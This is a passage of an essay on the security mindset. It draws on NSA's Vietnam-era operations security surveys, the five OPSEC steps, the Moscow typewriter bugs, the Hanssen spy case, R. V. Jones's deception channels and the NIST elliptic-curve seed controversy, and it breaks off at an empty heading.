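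These figures are encouraging, but they compare only two months at two stations. There was no comparison group, such as a set of raids for which procedures stayed the same. The baseline is also uncertain, because earlier in the same chapter NSA's historian gave the same 34 percent and eight and a half hours for the whole of 1966. NSA would also have recorded a similar fall if the stations had started sending alerts by telephone line instead of radio, as it suspected another enemy network did later in the war.

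The history also contains evidence that the enemy still had some warning of most strikes. Intelligence reports from 1970 described American radio broadcasts called Heavy Artillery Warnings, which both sides understood to be about B-52s. Enemy units that intercepted them learned the target's coordinates and the time of the strike, usually ten to thirty minutes before the bombs fell. According to NSA, this gave the enemy short-term warning of almost all B-52 missions. So the 5 percent can't be read as the share of strikes that the enemy knew about, at least by 1970. The survey may have reduced the enemy's warning time more than it reduced the number of strikes the enemy knew about in advance.

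The drones had a more conventional problem, and the survey led to a fix like one any communications engineer would have recommended. The Air Force installed an encrypted teletype link between Bien Hoa and Da Nang, two air bases in South Vietnam that exchanged messages about the flights. The link was working within a week of the Pacific command's communications staff hearing about the problem.

The journalist Joseph Trevithick (2015) quoted another NSA history, *On Watch*, on the results in *NSA Spies Helped Save Drones From a Fiery Death Over Vietnam*. Drone losses reportedly fell sharply the day after the first improvements and stayed low for some time. When losses rose again, investigators found that the cargo planes that launched the drones were still sending unprotected messages. After those planes got new equipment, losses to enemy action fell from two or three a week to one or two a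 year.

The released version of *Purple Dragon* contains no figure for drone losses, so it doesn't confirm this. The next-day improvement is weak evidence by itself, because at two or three losses a week most days would have passed without one anyway. Trevithick also cited an official report that the Air Force lost more than 100 drones between 1970 and 1972. The Pentagon believed that enemy forces had conclusively shot down only 15 of them, and that malfunctions were the more likely cause of many other losses. Losses to enemy action probably did fall a lot, but 15 in three years is five a year, so "one or two a year" looks too low for that period.

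The survey team could do little to reduce the warning North Vietnam got of ROLLING THUNDER strikes, because its radar could detect the fighter-bombers whatever the Americans did about their messages. The team considered changing how the refuelling aircraft communicated, but decided that this would complicate refuelling without shortening the enemy's warning much. It made no major recommendations beyond those it had already made for the other operations.

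Improvements were also almost always temporary. After surveys of ground troops and of river forces in the Mekong delta, NSA intercepted fewer enemy alerts, and American units usually made contact with the enemy more often. But when the enemy lost one source of information, he looked until he found another, and the survey had to start again. Engineers rarely have this problem with accidents, because no opponent is adapting to their repairs.

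In BOLD MARINER, a 1969 landing, US Marines working with American and South Vietnamese soldiers inland captured 470 suspected guerrillas on the first day. NSA's historian called this proof that the plan had stayed secret. It is some evidence of surprise, but the captives were only suspects, and nobody knows how many the Marines would have caught if word had leaked.

### What the enemy was collecting

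In 1969, American soldiers captured 12 of the 18 members of an enemy radio interception unit near Saigon, along with about 2,000 documents. The capture led the Americans to raise their estimate of how many people were intercepting allied communications in South Vietnam from no more than 300 to at least 4,000, and possibly 5,000.

The original investigators were apparently right about the ciphers, since there was no evidence that the enemy had broken high-grade American systems. But the enemy's interceptors seldom needed to break them, because allied soldiers said so much over unprotected radios. The soldiers called for air strikes, gave the locations of casualties who needed evacuation, and read out map coordinates. Even a request for food could indicate what a unit was about to do. Some soldiers invented their own codes, but one prisoner said his side could almost always break these within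 six hours.

Encryption also failed when people discussed encrypted messages over an open radio. Some South Vietnamese units did this to correct mistakes or help the other side decode a difficult passage, so an eavesdropper could learn the meaning without breaking the encryption. *Remembering the Lessons*, another NSA history, describes how the US struggled to decide how much help with secure communications to give an ally whose security was lax, and never really found a solution.

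A captured North Vietnamese lieutenant colonel described how he predicted American ground operations without intercepting anything. He watched for movements of troops and supplies, new units, certain kinds of reconnaissance aircraft, and more patrols and radio traffic than usual. Local civilians and South Vietnamese troops also behaved differently beforehand. Sometimes he could estimate the date of the next operation from the date of the last one alone, because the Americans left such regular gaps between operations in the same area.

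Survey teams found similar habits outside the war. In South Korea, the US Army flew in South Korean troops to catch infiltrators from the North, but only one day a week, alternating between Wednesdays and Thursdays, and always took them out after 24 hours. An infiltrator who noticed the pattern could avoid the troops by crossing on a Saturday.

Soldiers kept to fixed times and routes because these are easier to plan, and because people make fewer mistakes when they do the same thing every week. A safety engineer would often recommend such a routine, but an observant enemy can use it to predict when and where the soldiers will move.

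### The five steps

The teams' improvised method became formal policy two decades later. On 22 January 1988, President Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive Number 298*, which required operations security programmes in government departments and agencies with secret or sensitive national security work. The directive set out five steps: identifying critical information, analysing threats, analysing vulnerabilities, assessing risk, and applying countermeasures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff used the same steps in their operations security manual, and CDSE's *DON OPSEC* (2026), a US Navy training text from the military's security training centre, still teaches them.

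*Critical information* consists of the few facts that would let an adversary defeat an activity. For a B-52 raid, these would include the target and time of the attack. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), a guide from the office that helped departments carry out the directive, calls such facts "nuggets" and "core secrets". An organisation may also need to protect another's secrets. A fuel supplier, for example, might have no secrets of its own but know when a squadron is about to leave.

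Keeping the list of critical information short is hard. The examples in CDSE's training text include deployment dates, acquisitions, training, travel itineraries, passwords, social security numbers and bank details. All of these deserve some protection, but they aren't all critical to the same activity, and access control already exists to protect passwords. A team that treats everything as critical has no way to decide what to protect first.

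The second step is to work out who the adversaries are, what they want, and what they can collect at that time and place. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff gave the example of an important official. Terrorists may want to know where the official will be on Tuesday, while a foreign intelligence service may care more about what the official is working on, so a precaution that stops one adversary may not stop the other.

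The estimate of 300 interceptors shows how badly this step can go wrong. After the war, some survey teams practically skipped it. They studied exercises that had no clear enemy, and listed possible security violations without asking whether anybody could exploit them or would want to. According to NSA, these surveys often showed that the people carrying them out didn't understand what operations security was for.

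The third step is to go through the activity in order, as the adversary would see it, and look for *indicators*, the observable actions or pieces of open data that help someone infer the critical information. In the B-52 case, the flight notices were indicators, and so were the bombers' call signs, which prisoners said stayed the same from mission to mission. Indicators are often easiest to find in supporting activities such as maintenance, budgeting and deliveries, where the people doing the work may not know there is anything to hide.

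The fourth step compares the harm that a leak would cause, and how likely it is, with the cost of preventing it. In simplified form, a countermeasure is worthwhile if

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*,

where *p*₀ is the chance that the adversary learns and uses the information without the countermeasure, *p*₁ is the chance with it, *L* is the resulting loss, and *C* is the cost of the countermeasure. This explains the decision about ROLLING THUNDER. The loss could be a pilot's life, so *L* was very high, but radar made *p*₀ and *p*₁ nearly equal. Even a fairly cheap change to refuelling wasn't worth making. In practice nobody knows these numbers precisely, and the Joint Chiefs left it to commanders to decide how much risk to accept.

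The last step is to choose countermeasures. The staff might change a routine, encrypt a radio link, or mislead the adversary, as spies have long done. If no countermeasure is good enough, the manager has to accept the danger or cancel the operation. The Joint Chiefs also wanted planners to decide in advance how to end each measure, so that future adversaries couldn't study it and find a way around it.

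Although the steps are numbered, teams often work on several at once or go back to an earlier one. They also have to keep checking after the countermeasures are in place, because the gains can be temporary, as they were in Vietnam.

### Why protecting secrets leaves out indicators

The 1988 directive acknowledged that the government already had programmes to protect classified matters. It justified another by saying that public information and detectable activities can reveal that secret work exists, and sometimes what it involves.

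A classification officer normally looks at one document at a time and judges how much harm its release would do. Most indicators would do none on their own. A delivery note for aviation fuel isn't secret, and neither is a canteen's early opening time. They become harmful only in combination, and the person who handles the fuel may never see the canteen's schedule. Many indicators aren't documents at all, so nobody can stamp them secret. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff pointed out that traditional security programmes often lack the authority even to identify indicators, let alone protect them.

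Classifying more things wouldn't solve this. A civilian controller can't use a secret flight plan he isn't allowed to read, and a fuel truck has to drive through the gate even if its paperwork is classified. The remedy is often to change the activity, for example by giving notice later or varying the day. A security officer usually can't order a squadron to fly on a different day, which helps explain why the Joint Chiefs described operations security as "an operational function, not a security function". They wanted the mission's planners to be responsible for it, with specialists advising them.

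Access control doesn't help either when the evidence is a regular gap between patrols. But operations security and cybersecurity overlap, as the drones showed, and encryption removes some indicators completely.

The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff thought the principles were familiar from everyday life. People going on holiday put a lamp on a timer and ask a neighbour to collect the newspapers, because a burglar could infer that the house is empty from dark windows and a pile of papers, neither of which is confidential.

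### How small clues add up

George Washington wrote that intelligence collection should include even minor details, because they can lead to valuable conclusions when combined with more serious information. The DCMA, the Pentagon agency that oversees defence contracts, still quotes this advice to its staff. Basic probability theory shows how much difference combining details can make.

Suppose bombers leave an air base on 5 percent of days. Each evening, a watcher outside the fence wants to predict whether they will fly the next day. The watcher can't read secret documents but has learned from experience how often three clues appear.

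| Clue in the evening | Before a raid | Before any other day | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reconnaissance aircraft returns late | 60% | 15% | 4 |
| The canteen prepares to open at 3 a.m. | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Extra fuel trucks arrive | 30% | 5% | 6 |

The likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second. It measures how much more often the clue appears before a raid than before other days. To combine the clues, the watcher starts with the odds of a raid, 5 to 95 (1 to 19), and multiplies them by each ratio.

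The late aircraft raises the odds to 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17 percent. The canteen raises them to 20 to 19, or 51 percent. The fuel trucks raise them to 120 to 19, or about 86 percent. No single clue would have raised the watcher's estimate above 24 percent, so an officer who judged each one separately could reasonably have called them all harmless.

This calculation assumes that once the watcher knows whether a raid is coming, seeing one clue doesn't make another any more or less likely. Real clues often violate this assumption because they have a common cause.

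Imagine 10,000 evenings, of which 500 come before raids. If the clues are independent, all three should appear on 45 of the evenings before raids (500 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3) and on about 7 of the other 9,500. A watcher who predicts a raid whenever all three appear is therefore right about 45 times out of 52, the same 86 percent.

Now suppose that 475 of those 9,500 days have training exercises, and that the base prepares for an exercise exactly as it does for a raid. All three clues will appear before about 43 of the exercises. If each clue is still as common overall as before, it must be a little rarer on ordinary days, and all three will appear before only about 3 of those. The watcher now sees all three clues about 91 times, and a raid follows 45 times. The watcher's confidence should therefore fall from 86 percent to 49 percent, even though each clue has the same likelihood ratio as before.

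A watcher can also mistakenly count one clue twice. If two control centres repeat the same flight notice, the second copy adds almost no information. An analyst who treated them as separate sources would be too confident.

The base's staff can use the same arithmetic to choose which clues to hide. In the first version of the example, hiding the canteen's preparations and the fuel trucks would leave the watcher with only the late aircraft, which gives a probability of about 17 percent. The staff would have to hide those two clues every day, because if the trucks used a back gate only before raids, an empty front gate could become a clue too.

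British precautions in Boston gave away a military plan in April 1775, according to NSA's historian. General Thomas Gage intended to send about 700 soldiers to destroy military stores at Concord. He had already attracted attention by taking his best infantry off their normal duties and bringing boats ashore. On 18 April, a warship moved into position to control the ferry, patrols went out to stop messengers on the roads, and sentries received orders to challenge anyone leaving the city. Joseph Warren, the rebels' leader in Boston, realized what was about to happen and sent Paul Revere and William Dawes to raise the alarm.

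## What espionage cases show that access control leaves out

General Gage's precautions revealed too much to the rebels. Intelligence services also have the opposite worry, that a rival who knows it is being watched can stage what the watchers see. Access control determines who may read or change a report, but it can't establish whether an enemy invented the contents, whether the typewriter used to write it contains a hidden transmitter, or whether the clerk who filed it also works for a rival service.

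### Intelligence as a contest over channels

R. V. Jones was a physicist who built up Britain's scientific intelligence in the Second World War. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, he compared an intelligence service to a human head, which learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. A service learns through what Jones called channels, such as spies, intercepted radio messages and aerial photographs. One side opens as many channels as it can, while the other tries to block them and may also send false signals, preferably consistent ones, through as many as possible.

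The watcher can respond by adding channels or by collecting more detail through existing ones, so that a fake must match the real thing more closely. For example, an inflatable tank may fool an ordinary camera, but it will look wrong on a thermal camera, and there will be no radio traffic from a crew.

Suppose a deceiver has to fake every channel a watcher monitors, and has a 50 percent chance of faking each one convincingly. With four separate channels, the chance of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Adding two more channels cuts it to 1.6 percent. Improving the original four instead, until the deceiver has only a 25 percent chance with each, cuts it to 0.4 percent.

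Agreement between independent channels is the main check on deception. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because a careful deceiver makes the false signals match. During the Second World War, the British controlled practically all of Germany's agents in Britain, so a German officer who compared those agents' reports was checking one British-controlled source against another.

Channels can also lose their independence by accident. Jones warned that a source who hears too much about what the service already knows may unconsciously slant later reports to fit. The service then gets its own opinion back and mistakes it for confirmation. But some of his best sources worked better the more he told them, so he treated how much to tell a source as a compromise.

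In an earlier essay, *The Scientific Intelligencer*, Jones described how one channel helped him sort out another. Photographs of Peenemünde, a German test site, showed what seemed to be a rocket about 45 feet long. British experts thought it must weigh 80 tons, because the only practicable rockets they knew burned cordite in a heavy steel case. A rocket that heavy would be pointless unless it carried about ten tons of explosive. Agents and prisoners also supplied hundreds of reports, many of them bogus.

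In June 1944, a test rocket fell in Sweden. Engineers who saw the fragments reported a pump that appeared to be lubricated by the fuel. This reminded Jones's staff of a textbook process for liquefying gases and convinced them that the fuel was liquid oxygen. They went back to the reports and kept only the five that mentioned liquid oxygen, all of which gave surprisingly low weights. The staff told the War Cabinet to expect a 12-ton rocket with a one-ton warhead, while the experts still said this was impossible.

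The test worked because the wreckage was independent of the informants, and somebody inventing a rocket had little reason to mention liquid oxygen. It was not conclusive by itself. If 300 of the reports were invented and one in 60 of those happened to mention liquid oxygen, five false reports would have passed. The five reports that did pass also agreed on the rocket's weight, against the prevailing opinion in London, which is more persuasive.

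Jones treated his own country's scientists as another source of intelligence, calling them spies on the laws of nature who were usually reliable but sometimes wrong. For example, each German night-fighter station had two radar dishes, and only one had searchlights around it. Jones's staff concluded that the dish with searchlights followed the bomber and the other followed the German fighter. British radar experts said the other dish was a spare, because that was British practice and it was very hard to combine readings from two radars accurately enough. The Germans had managed it. Jones needed to know how they did the job, which could differ from the method the experts knew to be best.

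Jones's method could fail even when nobody was lying. Each launching site for the V-1 flying bomb had a fuel store in two halves, separated by a blast wall. His staff knew of two chemicals that the Germans used together in rocket motors but had to store separately, and found that men used to handling them had joined the flying-bomb regiment. The store could hold enough to send 20 bombs, the usual number on a site, as far as London. All this suggested, wrongly, that the bombs had rocket motors. The chemicals powered the launching catapult, and the bombs arrived already filled with ordinary fuel. The clues were genuine and consistent, but they fitted both explanations.

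### What deceivers exploit

*Deception Maxims*, a 1980 study sponsored by the CIA, compared rules of thumb about deception with history, psychology and game theory. Its historical cases came largely from Barton Whaley's collection of twentieth-century military operations. The best known of its ten maxims, Magruder's principle, is that strengthening a target's existing belief is easier than changing it. In 1944, for instance, the Allies pretended that their main landing in France would be near Calais, where German commanders already expected it.

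Another maxim, Jones's lemma (named after R. V. Jones), holds that deception gets harder as the target gains channels of information, but more convincing as the deceiver controls more of them. Other maxims concern getting the target used to false alarms, finding out whether the target believes the story, and not making planted evidence too easy to find.

Magruder's principle holds that it is easier to deceive people by reinforcing what they already believe than by changing their minds. Such deception is hard to guard against because people usually check evidence that fits their beliefs less carefully than evidence that surprises them.

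The sample is a weak basis for general laws. Historians can only collect deceptions that somebody discovered, and they are more likely to write about a famous surprise than about a ruse that the enemy ignored. Testing whether exploiting beliefs makes deception more successful would have required a fair sample of failures. Commanders also hold many expectations at once, so a historian looking back can usually find one that the deception matched. Most of the cases are battles, which may be a poor guide to spying on an office for eight years.

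The maxim is still useful as a warning about where to look. In the next two cases, investigators missed an attack partly because they expected it elsewhere.

### The typewriters in Moscow

Between about 1976 and 1984, Soviet intelligence read documents as American diplomats' staff typed them. According to *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an official NSA history, the Americans found out after an allied country warned them in 1983 about a bug it had discovered in equipment at its own embassy. The ally was France, according to Crypto Museum, a website about the history of cipher machines, and the bug was in a teleprinter in Moscow. NSA's analysts decided that the Soviets wouldn't have developed anything so expensive for a single device, and that the American embassy was a likely target.

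President Reagan approved a plan called GUNMAN in February 1984. NSA shipped about ten tons of replacement equipment to the U.S. embassy in Moscow, let most staff believe it was an upgrade, and took the old machines back to Maryland to x-ray them. On 23 July, a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. When he x-rayed the whole machine, he found circuits hidden in a metal bar that ran along its length.

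A Selectric prints with a small ball that has the characters on its surface. When the typist presses a key, metal arms turn and tilt the ball to the right character, and each character needs its own combination of movements. The Soviets had replaced six of these arms with non-magnetic copies that had a strong magnet in the tip. Sensors in the bar detected the magnets moving, and the bug turned each movement into a four-bit code. Once it had stored eight characters, it sent them by radio in a short burst to a nearby listening post.

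Four bits allow only 16 codes, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so some characters had to share a code. NSA's analysts worked out how the Soviets could probably recover the text statistically, much as a reader can guess a smudged letter from the rest of the word. The bug also missed spaces and hyphens, because the ball didn't move for them.

Encryption didn't protect the text, because the bugs captured it before anyone encrypted it. Access control didn't help either, since the typists were authorized to type the documents. Soviet officers most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters on their way to the embassy, so they wouldn't have had to get past the Marine guards. NSA's engineers thought a skilled technician could install a bug in half an hour.

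Inspectors did search the embassy for bugs, but the Soviets had designed theirs to avoid detection. The bugs transmitted in bursts on the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, so that the broadcasts would hide them. The Soviets could switch the bugs off by remote control when inspectors were in the area, and they had filtered out the signals that one type of American detector picked up. Much of the inspectors' equipment dated from the 1950s and was too slow to register the bursts.

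Inspectors also came close to finding the bugs in 1978. They discovered an antenna in the embassy's chimney, but nobody worked out what it was for. A technician who examined typewriters that year assumed any alteration would be in the power supply, so he x-rayed only the motor, the switch and the capacitor. The bugs then in use ran on batteries and did not alter those parts. Six years later, many of NSA's searchers expected to find a bug in the cipher equipment, and they searched all of it before the typewriters.

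The way the Soviets treated their own typewriters had been another clue. They forbade their staff to use electric ones for secret work, sent manual ones to their embassies in diplomatic bags, and kept them in sealed containers between uses. Like the warship and patrols in Boston, these precautions suggested what the people taking them knew. According to Maneki, the US State Department did nothing to protect its typewriters despite signs that the Soviets were exploiting them.

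NSA and its partners eventually found 16 bugs, 13 from the Moscow embassy and three from the consulate in Leningrad. Nobody knows how much the bugs revealed. The State Department destroyed its inventory records every two years, so the FBI couldn't determine who had used which machine.

Maneki, an NSA historian, calls the discovery proof of the talent of the agency's technicians. The man who made it said he had been lucky, and that after so many x-rays he could easily have missed it. His colleagues were looking only because an ally had found something, and the Soviets didn't control that source of information. Years of inspections at the American embassy had, on their own, found only an unexplained antenna.

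### A trusted agent at the FBI

There was no sign that any American had helped to bug the typewriters. Robert Hanssen, by contrast, was an *insider*, someone who misuses legitimate access. He was an FBI agent who worked mostly in Soviet counterintelligence, and he spied for Moscow in three periods between 1979 and 2001. His information contributed to the execution of at least three people who had been spying for the United States, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003).

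Hanssen's jobs entitled him to read many of the secrets he sold. He could get the rest because the FBI was weak at *compartmentation*, the practice of dividing information so that people see only what their work requires. He spent hours in an unmonitored file room in New York reading about Soviet sources, and later browsed the FBI's computerised case system in much the same way. When the FBI learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested its two best KGB sources, a task force tried to list everyone who had seen their files. It couldn't, because the FBI controlled its documents so poorly.

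During the last period of his spying, Hanssen searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address, and for the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system recorded searches, but the FBI reviewed those records only if someone had already alleged wrongdoing. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that an audit would have identified him as someone to investigate.

This makes Hanssen a less clear example than the typewriters. Reviewing logs and limiting access to those who need it are both standard cybersecurity practices. If the FBI had done both properly, it might have caught him years earlier without any special insight into spies.

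Other lapses had more to do with how Hanssen's colleagues judged people. In the early 1990s, Hanssen broke into his supervisors' and colleagues' computers and read secret documents. He became nervous and reported the break-in himself, saying he had done it to show that the FBI's computers were insecure. Nobody questioned his explanation. Schneier's student at the car dealership also pointed out a weakness, and organisations generally want employees to do so. But a spy who needs an excuse can make the same report as a helpful engineer.

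A few years later, FBI computer specialists caught Hanssen trying to install a password-breaking program. He said he needed it to connect a colour printer, and he suffered no consequences. The technical defence worked, but the people who received the alert accepted a poor explanation from someone they trusted.

The FBI also had information from outside its computers. In 1990, Hanssen's brother-in-law, another FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser, but the supervisor dismissed it. Some colleagues had already noticed that Hanssen couldn't be trusted with sensitive information and had informally tried to limit what he saw, but none of this reached his security file. In Jones's terms, the FBI had several independent channels and nobody to collate them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended a permanent unit to ask every day whether there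 was evidence of a spy in the FBI.

Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. That may be partly an excuse, because he was not always cautious. In 1993, he walked up to a Russian officer in a garage, introduced himself as an FBI agent and tried to hand over a package.

Part of the problem was that security work had low status. Government Executive's *FBI valued career advancement over security, report says* (2002) reports that a commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, found that agents saw internal security as bureaucratic and security investigations as bad for their careers. Only months after Hanssen's arrest, the FBI loosened restrictions on the case system because they were apparently slowing its investigation of the September 11 attacks, according to Route Fifty's *Info security a low priority for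 FBI, report finds* (2002). The decision may have been right, since compartmentation also hides clues from honest people who could use them, but the commission found that the FBI had made it essentially without consulting its security branch.

### How the two practices compare

The table below compares what each trade usually emphasises. Individual organisations differ, and the FBI in Hanssen's time fell well short of good intelligence practice.

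| | Conventional cybersecurity | Intelligence practice |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | Computers, networks and data | Sources, plans and intentions, and the service's own understanding of its rivals |
| Where the boundary lies | Around the systems and accounts the organisation runs | Wherever an opponent can watch, interfere or persuade, including suppliers, customs sheds and employees' homes |
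| How people are treated | As users with permissions, who may make mistakes or lose a password | As possible recruits for either side, whose motives can change |
| Use of deception | Limited, mainly decoys | Routine, with the expectation that rivals are doing the same |
| How success is known | Tests, audits and counts of incidents | Comparison of independent channels, defectors' accounts and unexplained losses, often years later |

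The hardest difference to overcome may be in how each field knows whether it has succeeded. A hospital that loses its patient database to ransomware finds out the same day. A spy who copies a document leaves the original in place, and the bugged typewriters in Moscow worked normally for eight years. An intelligence service that has found no spies may therefore be safe or just looking in the wrong place.

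The two cases give mixed evidence on whether engineers and intelligence officers share one habit. NSA's engineers found and took apart the typewriter bug once somebody had told them to examine everything that plugged into a wall. One technician said his organisation learned from the experience to think beyond cipher equipment. This fits the view that engineers mainly need a wider threat model. The FBI's agents caught spies for a living, yet they rarely thought to ask about their own colleagues, so an intelligence background doesn't ensure that people will apply the habit inside their own organisation.

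Many security professionals would object that the table describes their field as it was decades ago. Companies now buy threat intelligence, meaning information about who is attacking whom and how. They set up decoy servers and fake files that no honest user has reason to access. Many have programmes to detect insider threats. The NIST catalogue that includes OPSEC also lists decoys, insider threat programmes and the sharing of threat information.

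In 1986, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer with no intelligence training who was looking after computers at a laboratory in Berkeley, California, noticed an intruder. He later planted fake files about missile defence to keep the intruder connected long enough for a trace. The man belonged to a group of German hackers who were selling what they found to the KGB.

The espionage cases also changed official practice. In 1985, partly because of GUNMAN, NSA renamed its communications security organisation "Information Security" and broadened its mission beyond protecting messages in transit. NSA also expanded its work on seals and packaging that reveal tampering. In 1988, the State Department built a facility to inspect and pack office equipment for its posts abroad. After Hanssen, the FBI created a corps of full-time security officers under a new chief (Route Fifty, *FBI shakes up security in wake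 of IG report on spy*, 2003).

This is a good reply, and it means that cybersecurity could in principle adopt almost everything in the table. But an organisation can adopt a measure without the thinking behind it. In 1984, an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship and asked the man in charge of its cipher keys how he stored them. The man said that the plastic bags the tamper-proof canisters came in were great for keeping fish bait. He had also taken all the keys out of their canister at once, when he should have removed only that day's, so the canister no longer protected them. Maneki tells the story to show the need for training.

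The FBI's search logs are a similar example. Justice Department regulations already required the audit function that could have exposed Hanssen. More than two years after his arrest, the FBI still relied on agents to check, only after the fact, who had looked at their own cases.

Most companies also can't use all the methods an intelligence service can. They can't recruit spies inside a criminal gang, and American law bars most private employers from giving their staff polygraph tests. Even where the law allows such measures, they can do a lot of harm to innocent people.

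### What suspicion costs

After the arrest in 1994 of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, some FBI managers proposed random polygraph tests. The FBI's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. That worry was reasonable. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, of whom five are spies, and uses a test that catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It will flag four spies and about 200 innocent people, so a person who fails has only a 2 percent chance of being a spy. A failed test could be a reason to look further, but it is a poor reason to end someone's career. Still, the case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who also spied for Moscow, shows the danger of not testing, and the FBI began random tests after his arrest.

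During the years when it missed Hanssen, the FBI suspected the wrong man. It believed the spy worked for the CIA and intensively pursued one CIA officer. The squad found no conclusive evidence but became convinced of his guilt, partly because he sometimes behaved oddly and partly because it thought an objective, scientific process had picked him out. Although several senior managers had serious doubts, the FBI sent the Justice Department a 70-page report and asked whether it could prosecute him. The FBI later exonerated him. Hanssen had meanwhile found the investigation on the case system and decided to warn the KGB about it.

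The CIA had made a worse mistake a generation earlier. James Angleton, who ran its counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, came to believe Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB defector who said that the KGB had a spy inside the CIA and would send false defectors to discredit him. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted parts of this, Angleton and others concluded that he was one of them. The CIA confined Nosenko for more than three years before deciding that he was genuine. The hunt for the spy turned up no one and damaged the careers of several loyal officers. Congress later authorized the CIA to compensate some of them.

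Angleton's theory was hard to test because it predicted that the KGB would send people to contradict Golitsyn, and honest defectors would also contradict him if he was wrong. A contradiction that is about equally likely either way should not change the odds that he was right, but Angleton's staff treated it as support. Under the theory, every Soviet source who disagreed was also a channel under KGB control, which removed the independent checks that Jones relied on.

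Suspicion can be much easier to resolve when the suspects can show their evidence. In December 1943, American commanders suspected that the signs of a German flying bomb were a hoax, intended to divert effort from the Normandy landings. They offered help on condition that their own expert could see all the evidence. Jones resented this, but he opened his files to H. P. Robertson, a Princeton mathematician. Robertson was convinced within an hour that the threat was real, and he later became Jones's deputy.

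A dispute over a widely used encryption standard took much longer to settle, mainly because the evidence was missing. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves, the equations behind many of the digital signatures that computers use to prove their identity online. To keep anyone from choosing a curve's parameters directly, the designers hashed an arbitrary 20-byte number called a seed and derived some of the parameters from the result. But NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them. If the agency had known of a secret weakness that affected a few curves, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

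This worry was sensible, and an example of the security mindset, because the design depended on the honesty of whoever picked the seeds. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The best explanation of the seeds came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, who recalled that they were made by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He had forgotten the exact words, so people tried to guess them.

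In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found the real origin of the ECDSA curve seeds. According to *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the answer was "just timestamps". An ordinary random number generator had produced the seeds, starting from the time on the computer's clock. Solinas's story was wrong, apparently because he had honestly forgotten, and the searchers had relied on it as their only source.

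Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, checked the result by writing his own version of the program (Valsorda 2026, *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*). The seed of P-256, the most widely known curve, is the 1,842nd number the generator produces when it starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997.

A coincidence is effectively impossible. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 2²⁶ seconds, so even if the program tried 2¹³ (8,192) seeds for each second, it would produce at most 2³⁹ of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. A seed made in some other way would have about a one in 2¹²¹ chance of being among them.

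NSA could still have picked a convenient second, so Valsorda calculated how many options that would have given it. If it could use any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each, it had about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The sabotage method critics had described needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. With a billion tries, the agency could have expected to find a weak curve only if the weakness affected at least one curve in a billion, and researchers have found no such weakness in 25 years. About half the seeds that pass the known tests never appeared in the standard. Valsorda found no good explanation for this, but his allowance of 16 seeds more than covers it.

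It is hard to say how much harm the suspicion did. Anthropic noted that most researchers already trusted the curves. Valsorda thought that the speculation had damaged confidence in sound systems, particularly among non-specialists. Robinson, writing for the non-profit that received the reward money, said in *A Good Day for Cryptography* (2026) that such doubt "chips away at trust". NSA could have prevented most of the doubt by recording how it made the seeds. Valsorda would now recommend the NIST curves over their main rival, though he added that newer signatures designed to withstand quantum computers are about to replace them.

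## What security professionals and students say in interviews

Official histories of spy cases record what investigators did, but rarely why one person noticed something that others missed. Interviewers can ask directly, but the answers may be unreliable. People often don't know why they noticed something, and those who volunteer to talk about a talent for security probably believe they have it.

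### Noticing, investigating and evaluating

Schoenmakers and colleagues studied the security mindset most directly. They showed cybersecurity professionals a minimal description of it, drawn from earlier writing, and interviewed 21 who strongly identified with the description. They then labeled passages of the transcripts and grouped the labels into broader themes, a method called thematic analysis.

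The researchers concluded that the mindset has three connected parts. Monitoring means watching for anything odd that might affect security. Investigating means looking into an oddity to find out whether a flaw is behind it. Evaluating means judging how much the flaw matters in its wider setting.

The three-part account of the mindset is broader than Schneier's. He attributed the questions about liability and insurance in his student's car-dealership example to domain expertise, but the three-part account includes them in evaluating, and therefore in the mindset.

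The spy cases give some support to the broader definition. Inspectors at the Moscow embassy noticed the antenna in the chimney, but their investigation failed. An FBI supervisor heard about Hanssen's unexplained cash from another agent and dismissed it. Angleton noticed a great deal and investigated it for years, but evaluated it badly. An agency that trained its staff only to notice things might end up with more people who make Angleton's mistake.

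The parts of the mindset also develop in different ways, according to Schoenmakers and colleagues. Participants said they monitored automatically, and many said that curiosity led them to investigate. *Article Review #1*, a student's summary of the paper, adds that participants described learning the mindset from communities and mentors. Evaluating presumably takes longer to learn, since it requires knowing what an organisation does and which losses it can tolerate.

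Threat hunters, who search an organisation's network for intruders that automatic alarms have missed, work in a roughly similar order. According to *Fuzzy to Clear* (2024), they start by reviewing what they have and putting it in context. They then explore the data, annotate what they find and write down what they think happened. They end a session by writing reports and involving other people. The three-part account does not include this last stage, where the FBI failed when colleagues' doubts about Hanssen never reached his security file.

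There was no comparison group, so the three parts may describe skilled fault-finding in general. A good mechanic also hears an odd noise, traces it and decides whether the car is safe to drive, but usually doesn't consider that somebody may have caused the noise on purpose.

### What the habit costs

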